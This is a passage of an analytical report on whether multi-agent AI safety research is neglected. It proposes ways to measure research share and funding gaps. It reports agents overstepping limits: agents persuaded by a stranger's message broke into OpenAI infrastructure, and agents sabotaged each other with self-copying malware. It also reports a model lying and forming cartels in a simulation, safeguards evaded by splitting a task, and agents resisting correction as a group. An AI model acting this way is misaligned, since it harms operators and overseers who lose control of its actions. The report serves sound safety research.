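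The incidents also don't show how large the harm could become. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. This is far less harm than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Estimating the expected harm would require knowing how often such failures occur among all the groups of agents now running, and nobody has published that rate.

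The number of agents is one reason to expect worse. Critch calculated that, to be 55% sure a million operations will all go safely, each must be about 99.99994% safe (0.55^(1/1,000,000)). This treats the failures as independent. Anderson argues that agents are more likely to fail together, since copies of one model tend to react alike. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails per day and someone can deal with it. If the agents always fail together, all 1,000 fail at once, on average every 2.7 years.

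Agents can fail together without interacting, though. Anderson distinguishes between bad ideas that spread among agents and a feature of a shared environment, such as a widely used website, that triggers failures in many agents. The website could affect agents that had never been in contact, so research on that danger wouldn't necessarily count as multi-agent safety research.

### Would other work remove the harm?

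This is probably the weakest premise for agents with one owner, and one of the strongest for agents with several.

Research on making single agents behave well might have been enough to stop the July attack. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the tests. It later measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during such a test, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also found that its current monitors, which read each agent's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had improved those monitors with hindsight, so the result may overstate how well they would have worked. Neither safeguard required a theory of how agents behave in groups.

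Checking agents one at a time works less well when no single agent does anything that looks wrong. The detergent agents in the earlier example had no bad intentions to detect. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing up the job, and Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against this kind of attack. He also cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents may resist correction as a group even if each one accepts it individually.

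Training an agent to avoid one problem can contribute to another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. A developer who tests only whether an agent resists manipulation would miss such an effect.

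Whether work on single agents reduces the need for work on interaction depends on how the two combine. Suppose each kind of work has a 50% chance of success, and extra money would raise the chance for interaction work to 60%.

| How harm arises | Gain if single-agent work has a 50% chance | Gain if it has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both kinds of work fail | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
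| If either kind of work fails | 5 percentage points | 9 percentage points |

The July attack resembles the upper row, because either well-behaved agents or a closed communication channel would probably have prevented it. The detergent spiral resembles the lower row, where progress on single agents makes work on interaction more valuable. Critch and Krueger argued something close to this.

Older fields such as game theory can also help. Game theory explains why rivals might collude and how changing the rules could make collusion unprofitable. But its standard models assume that each player's goals are fixed, whereas the July agents changed theirs after reading a message from a stranger.

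Researchers in distributed computing have studied for decades how a group of computers can agree when some of them are faulty. A classic result is that a group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. A group of 1,200 could therefore tolerate 399, far fewer than the 700 agents that joined the attack, if all of them count as faulty. The comparison is loose, since the agents were not trying to agree on anything for OpenAI, but it shows the difficulty with copies of one model. Engineers usually rely on faults staying rare, and a fault in a model is present in every copy.

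Computer security can do more. OpenAI's response to the attack includes stronger isolation between workloads and tighter limits on internet access, and both make it harder for agents to find each other. These measures don't help when agents are supposed to communicate. The hotel's shopping agent, for example, can't buy anything without exchanging messages with the wholesaler's pricing agent.

Companies also have commercial reasons to fix some of these problems. Critch judged that robustness research was never very neglected, because companies need robust products. OpenAI now lists "multi-agent alignment" among its priorities and is training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Other companies that sell teams of agents will probably do similar work. But the same companies train agents to cooperate because cooperation is useful, and OpenAI believes such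 training led to the unauthorised communication. Companies also have less incentive to fix problems that harm another company's customers.

People in AI safety have had a similar dispute about universities. One side argued that safety was less neglected than it appears from a list of dedicated researchers, because many academics work on relevant subjects such as robustness. The other side replied that people working on a different problem rarely solve the hardest parts of this one, so their work should count for much less. Some also noted that nearly every problem benefits from work in neighbouring fields. Such help changes a funder's priorities only if one problem gets more of it than another.

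Even if their work counts for much less because it is indirect, game theorists and security researchers could contribute more than the few specialists in multi-agent safety. But interpretability and robustness also get indirect help, from fields such as neuroscience and statistics. Multi-agent safety is less neglected than it looks relative to those areas only if it gets more indirect help than they do, and nobody seems to have tried to show that it does.

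### Would more effort help yet?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still advise waiting, because systems in which many organisations' agents deal with each other are only beginning to appear, and experiments today may study the wrong thing. Anderson mentions one possible example. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce, but in the July incident, agents persuaded each other to attack a company. The two don't strictly conflict, since OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, but Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate, in which case laboratory results could be falsely reassuring.

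Other experiments already look useful. Anthropic put agents into a shared codebase and told each to convert it to a different programming language. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-copying malware. Two teams in one company could easily give their agents conflicting instructions like these, so the experiment doesn't depend on guesses about a future economy of agents. Anthropic also found that a coordinated group and agents working separately discovered similar numbers of security flaws for the same amount of computing. This suggests that some of a group's apparent power comes simply from using more computing.

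There is also room for basic measurement. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the reports companies publish with new models: the simulated business competition and basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

However, money may not be the main obstacle. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which the company provided free. Twenty-five such investigations would use up the $10 million of the June 2026 call, leaving nothing to pay the investigators. OpenAI also chose to share the transcripts, which no grant could have bought.

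Another possibility is that the research exists but isn't being applied. *Safety's second way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames the July incident on the field's "monolith fixation", its habit of thinking about one powerful system at a time. The post gives no count to support this, only the remark that multi-agent work rarely reaches the front page of the two main safety forums. It also lists remedies that researchers had proposed before the incident, such as monitoring for collusion. If those remedies would have worked, OpenAI needed to apply them more than it needed new ones. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board, but the people who handled the security response in July didn't understand what that meant. Casper and Mindermann likewise write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

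Critch still gives a reason to fund research. Governments seldom require what companies can plausibly call impossible, so a working method makes a rule easier to pass. If nobody has shown that rival firms can test their agents together without revealing trade secrets, each firm can say that it's impossible. A demonstration would remove that excuse, even if no firm adopted the method voluntarily.

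The case for more spending therefore depends on whether the agents share an owner. Experiments are easiest when one company owns all the agents, but that company also has the data and a motive to run the experiments itself. Outside funding is harder to replace in research on agents with different owners, where there are still few real systems to study.

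## How the claim could be confirmed or refuted

Health researchers have several times tested the similar claim that medical funding neglects certain diseases. Their studies show that such a test can confirm or refute the claim, and that the result depends heavily on choices analysts make before they start counting.

### Medical funding and disease burden

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared its 2006 spending on 29 conditions with each condition's burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to early death or disability. On average, a condition with twice the burden got 37% more money. Burden explained 33% of the variation in funding, compared with 39% in a study of 1996 spending.

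Gillum and colleagues then calculated what the NIH would have spent on each condition if it had followed its own average pattern. Depression got $335 million, which was $719 million less than predicted. AIDS got about $2.5 billion more than predicted, and diabetes $390 million more. By this standard, depression research was neglected and diabetes research wasn't, although both conditions do a lot of harm.

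Whether some conditions counted as overfunded or underfunded depended on the model. When funding had to rise in proportion to burden, with adjustments for hospital use, research on conditions around birth went from $297 million above the prediction to $194 million below it. Depression stayed underfunded and AIDS overfunded in every version of the model, so those two results are more convincing.

Later studies differ on how closely NIH funding follows disease burden. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that burden explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding across 46 diseases, while 2008 funding explained 88% of it. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found that none of five measures of burden explained more than about 5% of the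 variation in the same year. Carter and Gevorkian covered only 26 conditions and left out AIDS because it changed their results so much. Ballreich and colleagues also used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values.

Nobody has a measure of harm from AI equivalent to lost healthy years, so researchers can't copy this test directly. They can still measure shares of effort well, and they can use expert ratings or experiments in place of burden.

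### Rules to settle before counting

Whoever runs the count should publish the definitions, denominators, period and thresholds before looking at any papers. The three rules for multi-agent, multi-agent safety and multi-principal safety research can serve as definitions. Multi-agent research in general should be counted as a share of all AI papers, and the other two as shares of all safety papers.

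A calendar year works as the period if each paper is assigned to a year by the date it first became public. Mirto and colleagues used the same date to decide which papers were eligible.

Any threshold for a "low" share is a judgement, so the claim's supporters and sceptics should agree on one in advance. For multi-agent safety, 3% of safety papers would be reasonable. The conference count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* has 17 topics, so 3% is about half of the 6% or so that each would get in an equal split. Multi-principal safety needs a lower threshold, such as 1%, because it is only a part of multi-agent safety and a 3% threshold would almost automatically make it look neglected.

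Two coders should then independently label a random sample of papers without seeing their authors, institutions or funders. Ideally, one coder would believe the claim and the other would doubt it. Mirto and colleagues fixed their coding rules before the full count and published the totals under each reviewer's labels. Their multi-agent total rose from 47 papers to 49 after the two reviewers settled their disagreements.

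Even a careful coder isn't fully consistent. When Mirto and colleagues' main reviewer relabelled 85 papers after a week, 73 labels stayed the same. The 85 included all the papers that had seemed ambiguous, so agreement is probably higher for ordinary papers. A third coder should settle disagreements between the first two.

### Using a classifier without trusting it

A classifier can reduce the reading if people check both what it selects and what it rejects. Vargas, Schully and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality*, did this for 64,744 NIH projects. Their classifier predicted that 11,713 were about preventing disease. Analysts read 71% of those and 5% of the rest, then weighted the results so that each project sampled from the rest also represented about 19 others. Three analysts coded each sampled project separately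 before agreeing on its labels.

They estimated that 25.9% of prevention projects measured one of the ten leading causes of death, which together accounted for 74% of deaths. The method was precise enough to measure rare topics. Suicide appeared in 0.7% of projects (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 0.9%) and stroke in 2.7% (2.2% to 3.4%). But the coding took more than three years.

A count of AI safety papers could be much smaller. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 safety papers, and coders read all 300 and a random 1,000 of the other 9,700. They find 80 multi-agent safety papers among the 300 and two among the 1,000. Each of those two represents 9.7 papers, so the estimated total is 80 + 19.4, or about 1% of the 10,000. Because part of this estimate is extrapolated from only two papers, the true share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.5%. Unlike the correction formula, though, this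 method doesn't require knowing the classifier's error rates.

Grants need different treatment because a few large ones can dominate the total. Vargas and colleagues' interval for the leading causes' share of dollars was 1.76 times as wide as their interval for the share of projects. Measuring dollars as precisely as projects would therefore take a sample about three times as large (1.76² ≈ 3.1). For smaller funds, such as the Alignment Project with about 60 projects, reading every grant is easier than sampling.

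### How many papers to read

Suppose that coders read n randomly chosen safety papers and want to tell a true share of 1% from one of 3%. They expect 0.01n relevant papers in the first case and 0.03n in the second, with chance variation of √(0.0099n) and √(0.0291n). To keep the risk of error at 5% in each direction, the cut-off must be 1.645 of these standard deviations above the lower number and 1.645 below the higher one:

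0.01n + 1.645√(0.0099n) = 0.03n − 1.645√(0.0291n)

This gives n ≈ 494, but 600 is safer because the number of relevant papers must be a whole number. Coders who read 600 papers would expect to find 6 relevant ones if the true share is 1% and 18 if it is 3%. A cut-off between 10 and 11 would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case.

But the true share may well lie between the two. The share in the conference count was 1.9%, at which 600 papers would contain about 11, the cut-off. The next table shows the sample sizes needed for other questions. For comparisons between years, these sizes leave a 20% chance of missing a real rise.

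| What the count has to detect | Papers to read |
|---|---|
| The difference between 1% and 3% in one year | About 500 |
| The difference between 1% and 2% in one year | About 1,600 |
| The difference between 0.33% and 1% in one year | About 1,500 |
| A rise from 1% to 3% between two years | About 770 in each year |
| A rise from 1% to 2% between two years | About 2,300 in each year |

A sample of 1,800 safety papers would cover every row but the last. Two coders who each read every abstract, at five minutes per abstract, would need 300 hours in total. They could then apply the cut-offs below, which allow for an undecided result. The top row needs a separate sample of 1,800 AI papers, and its 3% threshold is more arbitrary than the others.

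| Definition | Threshold | Share is low | Undecided | Share is not low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent research | 3% of AI papers | 41 or fewer | 42–66 | 67 or more |
| Multi-agent safety research | 3% of safety papers | 41 or fewer | 42–66 | 67 or more |
| Multi-principal safety research | 1% of safety papers | 10 or fewer | 11–25 | 26 or more |

If the true share of multi-agent safety were 1.9%, coders would correctly call it low about nine times in ten.

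Everything needed for this count is public. Coders could classify every safety paper from the big machine-learning conferences instead of a sample, since a language model identified only 1,743 for 2025–2026. They would still have to check whether the model missed any.

### What each result would mean

A low share under all three definitions would support the broadest version of the claim, that AI researchers mostly study one system at a time. Existing counts make that result unlikely, because research on interacting agents has a long history and its own conferences.

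The share could also be low for both kinds of safety research but not for multi-agent research in general. Researchers would then be studying interaction without looking much at the harm it can cause. A funder might then do best to pay people who already work on groups of agents to study how those groups fail, which would be quicker than training new specialists.

If multi-principal safety were the only part of multi-agent safety with a low share of research effort, the general claim about multi-agent safety would be wrong, at least as a claim about shares. The case for the June 2026 funding call would still hold, because its funders want research on agents that different organisations deploy.

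Fast growth from a low base would be harder to interpret. A rise from 1% to 3% in two years would suggest that researchers had responded to the warnings, and that any advice to spend more should rest on new evidence. But some of the growth might come from relabelling. Carter and Gevorkian report that after the US government greatly increased funding for Alzheimer's disease, some researchers mentioned the disease in grants that had little to do with it. The $10 million call could similarly lead researchers to add the word "multi-agent" to work that has little to do with the topic.

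To guard against this, coders could ignore what authors call their work and apply the same rules every year. Each new batch should also include some papers from earlier years, without the coders knowing which ones they are. If coders count more of the old papers as relevant than they did the first time, part of the apparent growth comes from looser labeling.

### Good proposals without funding

The share of AI research effort spent on this topic can't show whether more money would help. A better sign would be many good proposals that funders had to reject. Schmidt Sciences holds the applications and reviewers' judgements for the June 2026 call, but neither was public in early October 2026.

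The most useful figure would be the total cost of the proposals that reviewers considered good enough to fund. If that total were $40 million and the call paid out $10 million, the main constraint would be money. If the call paid out only $6 million because good proposals ran out, the area would need researchers more than money. Reviewers should judge quality before they know how far the budget will stretch, because otherwise they may call proposals weak when there just isn't money to fund them.

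The number of applicants is much less informative. Schmidt Sciences chose 19 researchers from more than 300 applicants for another programme, on AI and jobs, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). That success rate of less than 7% doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants deserved funding.

Even a total for good proposals would need some correction. Applicants to the June call could submit several proposals and apply in both funding tiers, so the total might count one idea twice, with a different amount requested each time. Reviewers also considered whether companies would solve the problem anyway, and a proposal that failed on this point could still be good research. The total would also leave out company-led projects, because companies couldn't apply as lead organisations.

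General safety funds may also reject many good proposals, so the figure needs a comparison. The Alignment Project planned a second round for summer 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its organisers could calculate the same figure for that round. If both calls had to turn down three-quarters of their good proposals, safety research as a whole would be short of money, not just multi-agent safety.

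Changes in a funder's terms are weaker evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation may have dropped living stipends for new doctoral fellows because it had more good students than it could fund, or because students could get stipends elsewhere.

### What the last grants achieve

Funders could also compare teams that narrowly won grants with teams that narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a difference in their output two years later would mostly be due to the grants. If the rejected teams did much the same work with other money, another grant in this area would add little.

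The June call is probably too small to settle this alone. If 75% of the funded projects and 50% of the rejected ones produced a useful result, detecting that difference with 80% reliability would take about 58 projects in each group. The call might fund between ten and a few dozen, so several funders would have to combine their records.

A simpler test is possible because O'Brien and colleagues asked experts about the effect of an extra $10 million over two years, which is almost exactly what the call will provide. The experts' average tractability rating of 4.00 for multi-agent security therefore amounts to a forecast of significant progress. The researchers also asked what would best indicate progress, so a panel could pick a few indicators now and check them in 2028.

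Schmidt Sciences will be able to check earlier, because it will read a yearly report on each large project before paying for the next year. The fraction of projects it stops early would be a rough measure of how well the funding was working. The reports do not have to be public, although most teams will presumably publish their results.

### Safety fixes that fail in groups

The argument for separate research on interaction rests on the assumption that making each agent safe won't make a group safe. Researchers can check this by testing whether safety fixes that work on single agents, such as training methods or monitors, also work on agents that can communicate.

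A connected group of agents has to be compared with the same number of agents that can't communicate. If one agent causes harm in 1% of runs, at least one of ten separate agents will cause harm in 9.6% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰), without any interaction. An experimenter who compared a connected group of ten with a single agent would wrongly attribute most or all of that increase to interaction.

Researchers could count a fix as failing in groups if connecting the agents at least doubles the harm that remains after the fix. They should draw the fixes at random from published work, because a collection of known failures would exaggerate the problem. If none of 30 fixes failed, the true failure rate would probably be below 10%, and single-agent research would look like a good substitute for studying groups. If ten failed, the case for studying groups would be much stronger.

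Outside researchers can run these experiments on models that anyone can download, and publish everything. Only the AI companies can run them on the safeguards of their most advanced systems, and most of that data is private. The companies' results would be more relevant to current products, but the companies have a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards work.

### Comparison with an equally important area

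Expert ratings of importance can partly stand in for disease burden. If experts consider two areas equally important and one gets ten times as many papers, there is a stronger case that the one with fewer papers is neglected. The ratings and the conference counts are both public, and the next table pairs them as closely as their categories allow.

| Area that experts rated | Importance | Tractability | Papers on the nearest conference topic |
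|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 45 (multi-agent safety) |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 53 (monitoring) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 657 (interpretability) |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 9 (AI control) |

Multi-agent safety looks badly neglected compared with interpretability, about as well supported as monitoring, and better supported than AI control. The comparison with interpretability is less fair than it looks, because many of the 657 papers must be about the inner workings of models, and the experts rated "feature and circuit analysis" at only 3.43 for importance.

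The ratings are too imprecise to identify a single correct area to compare with multi-agent security. With only seven raters, the 95% confidence interval around its average importance rating extends half a point either way, and more than 20 areas outside multi-agent research have averages in that range. A fair test would use all of them and settle the list before anyone counted papers. It would also need more raters, preferably including people who don't work on the areas they rate.

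### The estimates side by side

The next table collects the existing estimates. "Empty" means no usable figure exists, and "partial" means the figure covers only some of the cell.

| Definition | Papers | Money | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent research | Partial: 17.9% of papers on validating AI agents, 2019 to March 2026 | Empty | Empty |
| Multi-agent safety research | 1.9% of safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026; 0 of 80 company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | $5.8–36.4 million in the year after the June 2026 call's awards; 0.5–5.2% of all safety spending, estimated for 2024 | 20–25 FTE in 2025; 0.7–2.2% of technical safety research. Missing figure with the largest effect: safety work by university multi-agent researchers |
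| Multi-principal safety research | Empty | Partial: up to $10 million from the June 2026 call | Empty |

Multi-agent safety has 1.1% of the field's FTE at the midpoints of Arb Research's ranges. Adding 37 company researchers, a generous allowance for unpublished work, would raise the share to 2.9%. If university researchers spent a hypothetical 1,000 FTE on multi-agent systems, adding a tenth of that instead of the company researchers would raise the share to 5.8%.

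Adding just 39 FTE, about 4% of the invented figure of 1,000, would raise the share to the 3% threshold. A random sample of about 200 papers from the AAMAS conference proceedings would be enough to tell whether 1% or 5% of that research is about safety.
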